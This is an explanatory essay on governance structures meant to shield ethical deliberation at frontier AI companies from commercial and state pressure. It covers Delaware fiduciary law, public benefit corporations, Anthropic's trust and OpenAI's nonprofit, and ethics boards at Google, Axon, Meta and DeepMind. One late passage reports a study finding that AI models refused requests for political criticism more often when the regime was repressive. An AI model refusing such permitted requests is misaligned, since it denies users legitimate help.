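# Governance structures that protect ethical deliberation at advanced AI companies from commercial and state control

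## Who controls a company, and the powers that can change it

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can replace those people. In an ordinary business, the owners can replace them. Some frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are structured differently. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Other companies have tried ethics boards or safety committees. All of these arrangements are meant to have people who do not profit from the technology weigh the ethical reasons for and against what the company does, and to make their judgment count even when following it costs the company money.

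A mission guardian is a person or body with no financial stake that holds power to protect a company's stated purpose, even against its investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), a critical study of OpenAI and Anthropic by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, uses the term throughout. The real power of these guardians is easiest to judge by comparison with the arrangement that nearly every other company uses.

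### The ordinary chain of control

Shareholders own a US company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law usually governs this arrangement. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any or all directors without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause. A shareholder majority that dislikes a decision therefore cannot reverse it directly but can replace the people who made it.

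Voting control varies considerably between companies. Venture capital firms, which fund young companies in exchange for shares, usually insist on board seats, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Through the board, they can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. They also take preferred shares, which carry extra privileges such as earlier payment and a veto over certain major acts. Sometimes the founder has control instead. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, which a Delaware court decided in 2024, a shareholder sued over Meta's conduct and accused him both as the company's controller and as one of its officers.

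Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act for the people or purpose they serve rather than for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, an explanation on Delaware's corporate law website, divides it in two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders and to set aside their personal interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to critically review what managers give them. But under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest.

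A board can act on ethical concerns, for example by delaying a product or turning away a customer, if it believes in good faith that the company will be better off in the long run. In an ordinary company, though, it cannot treat the public's welfare as a goal in its own right. According to a Delaware opinion reproduced in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally", as a means to the shareholders' benefit.

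In the Meta case, the shareholder who sued argued that most investors hold shares across the whole economy, so directors who raise one company's profits by harming everyone else also harm their own shareholders. The Delaware court rejected this argument, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders only as shareholders of that company. To show what this rule leaves out, the court gave the example of a factory that can choose a cheaper, dirtier process. Its owners collect all of the extra profit, while the surrounding community bears most of the pollution. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

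Even where the law gives directors discretion, shareholders' voting power tends to limit it. Leo Strine, then Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, made this point in *Can We Do Better by Ordinary Investors?*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Only shareholders can elect directors, vote on mergers and charter changes, and sue to enforce directors' duties. He argued that a board that only one group can replace will probably put that group first, whatever one thinks the law requires.

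Some people can influence a company without having a vote. Lenders write conditions into their loans. A customer who brings in a fifth of the revenue can threaten to leave, and so can a partner who supplies the computing power. Staff with rare skills can resign together. When most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do so in November 2023, the company reinstated the chief executive its board had just dismissed. All of these people can harm a company that ignores them, which in practice can give them as much influence as a seat on the board.

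### An eight-week delay

A hypothetical case shows what happens to an ethical objection in this chain. A company has finished a new model. It works, customers are waiting, and the finance department expects a profit of $50 million a week. Five reviewers on the company's safety staff have found signs that the model could help someone carry out a serious attack. They want eight more weeks of tests, which would cost the company $400 million in profit. They estimate that releasing the model now carries a one in fifty chance of a disaster that would cause $40 billion in damage, and they think the extra tests would remove nearly all of that risk.

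On those figures the expected damage is $800 million, twice the cost of waiting, but most of it would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the company would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own expected loss is then $80 million, so to the company, delaying looks like spending $400 million to save $80 million.

The reviewers write a memo. The chief executive takes it seriously but notes that a competitor will probably release something similar within the month. The largest customer has a contract to sign. An investor who is about to lead the next funding round asks about the launch date. Many engineers own shares and are also impatient. The managers who favour the launch brief the board, which discusses the launch for an hour and lets it go ahead.

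Nobody here has lied or broken a duty. The business judgment rule would probably have protected the directors whichever way they decided, so the law did not force the outcome. The reviewers lost because they had only their argument, while everyone on the other side could withhold a signature, an investment, a vote or their labour. They might have won by persuading the chief executive that the damage to the company would be far greater than a tenth. Objections of this kind sometimes succeed that way, but they usually lose. This is a poor safeguard because it works only when the danger to the public is also a danger to the business. The reviewers may also be wrong, since one chance in fifty is a guess, and a company that waited eight weeks for every such guess would not last long. But whether or not the delay was right, its merits had little to do with the result.

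### Five powers that give deliberation weight

Deliberation has weight when a body that weighs reasons can change a decision that owners, managers or a government would otherwise have made. This excludes a shareholder who blocks a release on a whim, because the shareholder has not weighed reasons, and a panel of philosophers whose report is ignored, because the panel cannot change the decision. The number of vetoes is a bad measure of a body's weight, because managers who know that a committee could stop a launch may run extra tests in advance, and then the committee never has to vote. From the outside, such a committee can look the same as one that approves everything.

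Designers have five powers to work with, and each would have changed the eight-week case in a different way.

The reviewers already had the right to give advice before the decision. Advice helps when the people in charge are willing to listen and either do not know something or have not thought it through.

The power of information is the right to see test results and internal documents and to speak with the staff who did the work. Boards have less of this power than they appear to, because directors meet rarely and depend on managers for most of what they know. If the directors had been able to question the reviewers without managers present, they might have spent more than an hour on the matter.

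An appointment right is the power to choose or remove directors. It works slowly, so a guardian with no other power cannot stop an imminent launch. But it changes directors' incentives, because a director who owes her seat to the guardian has a reason to give the guardian's concerns more weight.

A decision right is the power to approve, delay or stop a particular act, such as the release of a model. If the reviewers' committee had held one, the chief executive would have had to persuade the committee instead of the other way round. This is the most direct of the powers and the hardest to limit. A body that must approve every decision in effect becomes the management, with the same deadlines and perhaps, in time, the same habits, so a sensible design restricts the right to a short list of acts.

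Enforcement is the power to make a company keep its promises, through a court, a regulator or a contract. If the company had promised to finish certain tests before any release, the memo would describe a breach. Who could act on it would depend on standing, the right to bring a claim before a court. Shareholders have standing for breaches of directors' duties, but the strangers who would suffer the attack generally have none.

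Each of these powers is fragile without the others. A committee's right to stop releases is of little use if the committee learns of them only afterward, and guardians who appoint directors can lose that right if someone else can rewrite the charter.

### The forms that carry these powers

An ethics board is a group of employees or outside experts that a company asks to judge its projects. It can usually only advise, and the company can close it.

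A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Directors therefore don't have to justify serving those other interests by showing a benefit to shareholders, but shareholders still elect the board. Anthropic, itself a PBC, acknowledged in 2023 that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

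A controlling nonprofit is an organisation without owners that appoints the directors of a business, as at OpenAI. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its trustees hold property, which can include voting shares, and must use it for that purpose.

A special share class carries rights that a company's other shares lack. It can let a trust with no financial stake in a company elect part of its board, and Anthropic uses one this way. Under the Delaware Code, a charter can give one class the right to elect one or more directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Special shares can also carry information rights. For example, Anthropic must notify its trust of certain actions that would significantly alter the company.

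A board safety committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates authority over safety. Under Delaware law, even a single-director committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, although it cannot change the bylaws or take over matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. But the board picks the members, so a new board majority can replace them unless the charter or an outside agreement prevents it. Fan and Nguyen propose that lawmakers require every AI startup to have such a committee.

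### The pressures on guardians, and the case against them

Commercial pressure comes from the people who control a company and from anyone with leverage over them. Fried and Reiter list the usual sources: the need to raise money, partnerships with larger companies, indispensable founders, and employees who hold shares. The need to raise money is unusually strong at a frontier developer because each generation of models costs billions of dollars that the company does not yet have.

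If the waiting customer in the eight-week case were a defence ministry, it would own no shares and elect no directors, but it could cancel contracts, restrict what other suppliers may buy, or change the law. An appointment right that protects a board from its investors would do little against any of this. A government can also claim to speak for the public, which investors cannot.

That claim leads to the main objection to the whole idea, which is that nobody elected the guardians either. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", people who answer only to themselves. Critics had mostly worried that guardians would do too little and give in to financial pressure. Fried and Reiter accept this but add the opposite danger. Because nobody can replace the guardians and no pay scheme can reward them for serving humanity well, they may do too much, and damage both the investors and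 the purpose they were there to protect. The evidence is thin, since Fried and Reiter find only three companies, including an ice cream maker, that ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit, but the logic of the objection does not depend on the sample. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

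Anthropic's argument for guardians starts from externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public cannot, because it has no contract with the company. The larger the costs to the public, the less reason there is to trust a board that answers only to shareholders. This is a good reason to want someone to represent the public, but it does not establish that five trustees, or the directors of a nonprofit, will do so well. A government official could fairly ask why their judgment should outrank that of people whom voters can remove from office.

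One response is an override, which lets another group, such as a large majority of shareholders, set aside or abolish the guardian. Anthropic has one. An override limits the harm a reckless guardian can do, but it returns the final decision to the investors the guardian was supposed to be able to resist. Investors would want to use it in a situation like the eight-week case, even if the reviewers there were right.

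## Setting up an ethics board or a public panel

Most companies that want outside judgment start by setting up an ethics board, which requires no change to the charter and no shareholder vote. Such a board is far weaker than a guardian that investors would need to override. A chief executive can create or close one by announcing it in a blog post.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether the board sits inside or outside the company as one of the first choices a designer faces. An internal board consists of employees, who hear about projects early because they know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband the board at will, and a member who objects to a profitable launch is objecting to her own employer's plans. Members of an external board take longer to find out what is going on, but the board can have a contract that binds the company. Schuett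 and colleagues expect few companies to agree to a strong external board, because it would take power away from them.

### Who chooses the members

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter demanding her removal because of her views on transgender people and immigration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Critics also objected to a drone company executive on the council, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April, nine days later, Google announced that it was ending the council in a note at the top of the original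 blog post, Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*.

Schuett and colleagues take this as a warning about first appointments, since a bad one can bring down the whole board. Google could have argued that a council on contested questions should include conservatives, but it had picked the members itself, so it had no selection procedure that either side might have accepted.

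They suggest having a formation committee make the first appointments, with enough time and expertise to vet candidates. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board then took over selecting its new members. A committee of current members proposes them, and anyone may suggest a candidate. According to the Oversight Board (2026), it had 20 members in July 2026, and they serve three-year terms that the board can renew twice.

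A board is harder for the company to pack if its members choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. But then nobody outside can correct a board that drifts from its purpose, an objection Fried and Reiter raise against guardians in general. Rules for removing members involve the same trade-off between independence and accountability. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case.

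Fame is a poor basis for choosing members. Senior people can more easily get directors to listen, which matters a great deal on a board that can only advise, but they rarely have much time. None of the external boards that Schuett and colleagues studied seemed to require full-time work. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had two official meetings a year. If the reviewers in the eight-week case had taken their memo to a board like that, its members would have needed to understand the test results and be available that week.

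### Who pays them

Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who came to both regular meetings earned $15,000. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Schuett and colleagues think a light-touch board can manage without pay, but that a company will struggle to recruit good people for a demanding board unless it pays them properly. However, a company that pays a board directly can punish it for an unwelcome decision.

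Meta put a purpose trust between itself and its Oversight Board. Meta gives money to the trust, which funds a separate company that holds the board members' contracts. Meta promised $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. According to the Oversight Board's announcement of the second payment, Meta cannot take the money back, and the trustees can spend it only on the board.

This arrangement prevents Meta from withdrawing money but does not oblige it to give more. Later contributions were much smaller, at least $30 million in 2024 and $13 million in 2026, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. The board's annual budget was once about $20 million. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts for 2027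 and 2028, and might stop altogether after that. Staff expected layoffs. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, presented the latest money as a renewed commitment that secures the board's work through 2028. Both accounts can be true. A board that will need new money in two years has a reason to be careful about what it says now, even if nobody at Meta threatens it.

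A trust can avoid depending on repeated company payments if it starts with a large enough endowment. Meta's four contributions total at least $323 million. To pay out $20 million a year indefinitely from a 4 percent return, the trust would have needed $500 million at the start. A cheaper alternative is a contract requiring the company to give several years' notice before it stops paying, which at least lets members finish their terms without worrying about the next payment.

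### What the board may see

Outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them. Schuett and colleagues describe how this can go wrong without anyone lying, for example when managers send documents late or bury an important finding in a very long file. They advise boards to build relationships with a few trusted employees and check sources against each other. Board members can also sit in on project meetings, and the board can act as a contact point for whistleblowers. That would have given the five reviewers someone to approach outside their chain of command before the launch.

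Meta's board has had to work around this limit. Meta's cross-check system gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, so harmful posts could stay up for days while they were spreading fastest. After a whistleblower made the system public, the board investigated, and Meta admitted to it that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. The board made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported that, for 90 percent of the tasks in its review queues, the time to a decision fell by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. All of this comes from the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, which also concedes that the board never gets as much access as it would like. Board members got useful answers once they knew what to ask about, but they could not ask about practices they had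 never heard of.

Axon's ethics board had the information it needed, but the company did not consult it as promised. In spring 2022 the board voted against a pilot programme for drones armed with Tasers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, decided to announce drones for schools. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public before consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith went ahead, and on 6 June nine members resigned. Most press reports say the board had twelve members, while Schuett and colleagues say it had eleven.

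Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety, and he regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon could not have built anything for a couple of years, so no emergency justified bypassing the board. Friedman's argument seems stronger, because consultation is a small burden for a company and Axon could still have gone ahead afterwards.

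### Whether its rulings bind

A company can agree by contract to follow an external board's decisions. If it breaks the agreement, it may owe damages, but the board cannot make it comply. Schuett and colleagues doubt that an internal board's decisions can be binding, because the people those decisions would bind also control the board.

Binding power makes an ethics board more effective and the company's promise easier to believe. It also makes the board's mistakes more harmful, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors could overturn a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. If nine of the ethics board's twelve members (75 percent) voted to stop a release, at least six of seven directors would have to vote to go ahead.

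Voting rules can weaken a board even when its decisions are binding. A high quorum or a large required majority makes it harder for the board to act, and when most boards don't act, the company can proceed. The bylaws of Meta's board require eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting, which is as long as the entire delay the reviewers wanted, though a remote meeting requires only two days' notice.

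In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a small number and rules on whether each post stays up. In a passage reproduced by CYRILLA, the board's charter requires Meta to carry out the ruling promptly unless that could violate the law, and to look into whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way.

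Meta does obey the Oversight Board's rulings. *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (Bickert, 2021), Meta's own account, reports that the company restored the posts in three of the first cases in January 2021. A case from June 2026 is a better test, because Meta had resisted. Two users had reported an AI-generated sexualised video that impersonated a real woman, but Meta left it up, and only restricted it to adults even after the board asked about it. The board ordered Meta to remove it (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). In September, after another ruling, Meta said it would take down a fake video of a Scottish politician making invented remarks about refugees (Infostart, *Hamis AI-videók*, 2026).

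But these rulings concern single posts, and Meta writes most of the rules the board applies. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech. That April, the board let two posts about transgender people stand, finding that they broke neither the new rules nor the old ones. The NZ Herald reported in *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta's new hate-speech rules* that a minority of members thought the posts would have violated the old rules. If the minority was right, the posts stayed up only because Meta had changed its rules.

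Meta can ask its Oversight Board for a policy advisory opinion on larger questions, but the opinion is not binding. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of Community Notes, which lets users add context to each other's posts. The board said in April that Meta had acted hastily. Meta later asked the board for an opinion only on which countries, if any, to leave out when expanding Community Notes abroad, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. The board answered in March 2026 that expansion should be conditional and that the notes could be dangerous during elections and conflicts. It did not assess the decision to end fact-checking, according to MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026). A designer who wants advice on the biggest decisions therefore has to let the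 board choose its own questions.

A frontier developer would gain very little safety by copying Meta's Oversight Board exactly, because the board would rule on individual chatbot answers while managers kept deciding which models to release.

DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board with a single power, control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created, meaning roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. According to an account in *1843* magazine that 9to5Google summarised, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave the board this power. Nobody outside knew who sat on the board, though the three founders were rumoured to be members.

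Even if the contract says all of this, the board's power begins only when somebody decides that a system counts as general intelligence, and a company can build and sell many powerful systems before anyone does. The founders apparently wanted firmer protection too, because they spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. In April 2021, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Slashdot excerpted the story in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

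Schuett and colleagues credit an internal review committee at DeepMind with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. An internal proposal on military work had less effect, according to Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that it went no further before Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. By his account, the contract contains no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is one side of a dispute, but it is consistent with the structure Google chose in 2021, in which Google's own employees review the deals it wants to make.

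### Whether the company must answer in public

A company can commit to responding to a board's recommendations, which is weaker than committing to follow them. Meta must respond publicly to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them. It had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to Meta's own Louise Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. A duty to respond is a small burden on a company, and it forces somebody there to write down a reason, which journalists and regulators can then examine.

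How many of the recommendations Meta has carried out is harder to establish. In its five-year review the board puts the share at 75 percent. But the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a nearly identical figure, 74 percent, for recommendations that Meta had implemented, was still working on, or claimed to be following already. Meta's appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by status:

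| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

The table covers only some of the 326, so it does not give an overall completion rate, but it shows how much depends on whether "in progress" counts as success.

Some of the changes had measurable effects. After the board argued that an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei meant "down with" him and was not a death threat, Meta allowed it during the protests, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 percent across the same accounts. Meta had also been removing large numbers of posts that contained the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". After it relaxed that rule, the board's data team found a 19.5 percent rise in daily posts that used the word and had more than 50,000 views. These figures suggest that the board has some real effect, although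 they come from its own review and do not measure how many of the posts were harmless.

Using an ethics body mainly for public relations is called "ethics washing". Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told AFP in December 2025 that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Oversight Board began. He said an effective body would have to be much bigger and faster, with power over the systems themselves (*Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Dawn). The legal scholar Evelyn Douek takes a middle position in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*. She writes that the board has power only for as long as Meta allows it, but that it brought about meaningful reforms and exposed decisions that outsiders could not otherwise have seen.

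Douek's view fits the record best. Meta has honoured rulings it disagreed with, which it would not have to do if the board were a sham. But taking down a video costs Meta almost nothing, and so far there is no example of the board stopping something Meta badly wanted to do. Meta's compliance on posts is therefore weak evidence of how a frontier developer would treat a ruling that cost it $400 million.

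Events in October 2026 showed the difference between criticism and an order. The board found "recurrent enforcement failures" around elections in the United States and Brazil, and urged Meta to be more consistent. The day before, Brazil's top electoral court had ordered Meta to prove within 24 hours that it was treating both presidential candidates equally, as The Korea Times reported in *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026).

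The board also has ambitions beyond Meta. In July 2026 it published a study of models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests for political criticism more than twice as often when the regime in question was repressive. But only Meta has ever agreed to answer to the board. No other social media company had joined by its fifth anniversary.

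### How the board ends

Advisory board members have one strong form of leverage, which is to resign publicly. This worked at Axon, at least at first. The company halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Weeks of advice from the board, including a formal vote, had not stopped the project. The board had also had some influence before the dispute, as the departing members wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

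But members can resign only once. Axon set up a new council later that year, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. When Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, the people most likely to object had already left. Schuett and colleagues point out that staff can also threaten to leave, and a company that struggles to hire engineers may fear that more.

A company can end a board quietly by withdrawing its announcement, as Google did, or by letting the board's funding run out. A charter can make both more awkward by fixing members' terms, requiring a public explanation and a year's notice before closure, and letting the board publish a final report at the company's expense. These provisions would not stop a determined company from closing the board, but they would give members a year to tell the public what they know.

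### Asking the public instead

None of these boards can answer the complaint that nobody elected its members. Several companies have tried to address it at least partly by questioning a sample of ordinary people.

Anthropic ran the best-documented experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The two organizations asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own, and cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

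Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. Each statement's score is roughly the share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together. With two groups of equal size, a statement supported by 90 percent of one and 20 percent of the other has 55 percent support overall but scores 0.18. A statement supported by 55 percent of each group scores 0.30. The method favours statements acceptable to both sides, which makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one, though it may also favour bland statements.

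The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into a constitution, a list of written principles like the one Anthropic uses in training, and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The model did as well on language and mathematics as one trained on the company's version, and showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to add to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, so the public had only a small effect on the product.

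Meta has run larger panels, called Community Forums, for which it hired Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab uses a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again to show which opinions changed. In a 2022 forum, about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. A 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. Most of them were willing to let a chatbot draw on a user's past conversations if it told the user. Meta treated the results as advice, and it is hard to name a product decision that they reversed.

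In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI systems. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's own survey, in which about 1,000 people in a range of countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI revised some passages and declined to change others. Of the three companies, OpenAI connected public opinion most directly to a written rule, though it again kept the final decision.

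A panel's claim to speak for the public depends on who is in it. With a truly random sample of 1,000 people, the result for a yes-or-no question will usually fall within about three percentage points of the whole population's. But a minority that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about ten members in the sample, and countries where nobody ran the survey would have none. Companies also write the questions, which matters as much here as it did with Community Notes.

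Public panels are better suited to questions of values than to technical questions. Whether a chatbot should remember what a user told it last month is a question of values, and a thousand ordinary people have as good a claim to settle it as an ethics professor. Whether eight more weeks of tests would remove most of the danger from a new model is mainly a technical question. Answering it may require confidential evidence about how to carry out an attack, which would be unsafe to share with a thousand people. A panel could still decide in advance how much risk the public should bear for an earlier release, and a company could promise to apply that limit. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made no binding commitment of this kind.

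## Writing a public purpose into the company's charter

An ethics board or a public panel does not change the directors' legal duties. If a panel had told the company in the eight-week case that the public would not accept a one in fifty chance of disaster, the directors would still have had to justify a delay by its benefit to shareholders. Becoming a public benefit corporation changes that duty. Delaware created the form in 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company use it.

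The rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*. Ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC except where these sections change it. The charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its heading must identify the company as a PBC. Almost anything can qualify as a benefit, from art to technology, if it has a positive effect on people or interests other than the shareholders. Reducing a harm also counts, so a frontier AI developer could name reducing risks from AI as its purpose.

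### What directors must weigh, and what protects them

The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects with its public purpose, but the statute does not rank or weight them.

In the eight-week case, an ordinary board would struggle to say honestly that a delay was good for shareholders, because the company would spend $400 million to save $80 million. A PBC's board could record those figures in its minutes and add that the delay would spare people outside the company about $720 million in expected damage.

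The law treats a director as having met her duties in such a decision if she was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give her a conflict of interest, so founders and managers with large holdings can take part.

Delaware also lets any company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Unless a PBC's charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Under a typical charter, such a director would probably owe no damages even for ignoring the public purpose altogether. Drafters who want directors to take the purpose more seriously can specify in the charter that failing to balance the interests counts as bad faith.

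Delaware's courts first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students to study in the United States (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, 2026).

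In January 2025, MPower was about to breach a loan condition that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two funds that had already lent it money and owned about a quarter of its shares offered to lend more in return for the option to convert about $109 million of debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, whereas investors had paid $15.50 in 2021, and full conversion would give the funds about 85 percent of the company. A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers, then accepted this one in March without a shareholder vote, although holders of more than half of the stock had demanded one and the chief executive and the company's lawyers had recommended it.

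Holders of about 30 percent of the shares sued and lost. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because they must balance the price against the other two interests. It dismissed the claims because the shareholders had criticised only the search for better offers and had said nothing about how the committee had informed itself about the students or anyone else the deal affected.

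A public purpose in the charter protects directors who want to act well. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could turn down a buyer they considered reckless. For a frontier developer, this power may matter more than control over any single launch, because a buyer would acquire every model the company has.

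But the outcome at MPower did not depend on whether the deal helped any students. The shareholders had to allege facts suggesting that the directors had not considered the students at all. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the provision as a business judgment rule written into statute. Like the ordinary rule, it would protect the directors in the eight-week case whether they delayed the model or released it.

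The ruling may not settle the matter. Gibson Dunn cautions that the court decided the case before any evidence came in, that the shareholders had conceded a great deal, and that a higher court could disagree. The judge also left open whether courts should look more closely at how reasonably a PBC's directors balance the three interests when they sell control. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest. Future plaintiffs may well read those minutes, since the judge pointed out that the shareholders could have asked for the company's books and records before suing.

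### Who may sue

Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and only if they own enough of the company. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less. If a listed company has N shares outstanding at a price of p dollars, then:

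shares needed = the smaller of 0.02 × N and 2,000,000 ÷ p

The two amounts are equal when the company is worth $100 million, so in any larger listed company only the $2 million matters.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its November 2026 stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a hundred people with about $20,000 each could hold together. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering. If the 2 percent rule applied, plaintiffs would need 264 million shares, worth $21.9 billion.

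OpenAI's shares were not listed when it restructured in October 2025, so the 2 percent rule applied. Investors valued the company at around $500 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, so shareholders would have needed about $10 billion in shares to sue. Microsoft, with around 27 percent, and the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter, could each have sued alone. Most employees who owned shares would have held far less than 2 percent, even as a large group.

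A charity concerned about AI could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares and sell them later, so meeting the threshold would not cost it much. However, shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the company made the disputed decision, so the charity would have to buy before it knew what it wanted to object to.

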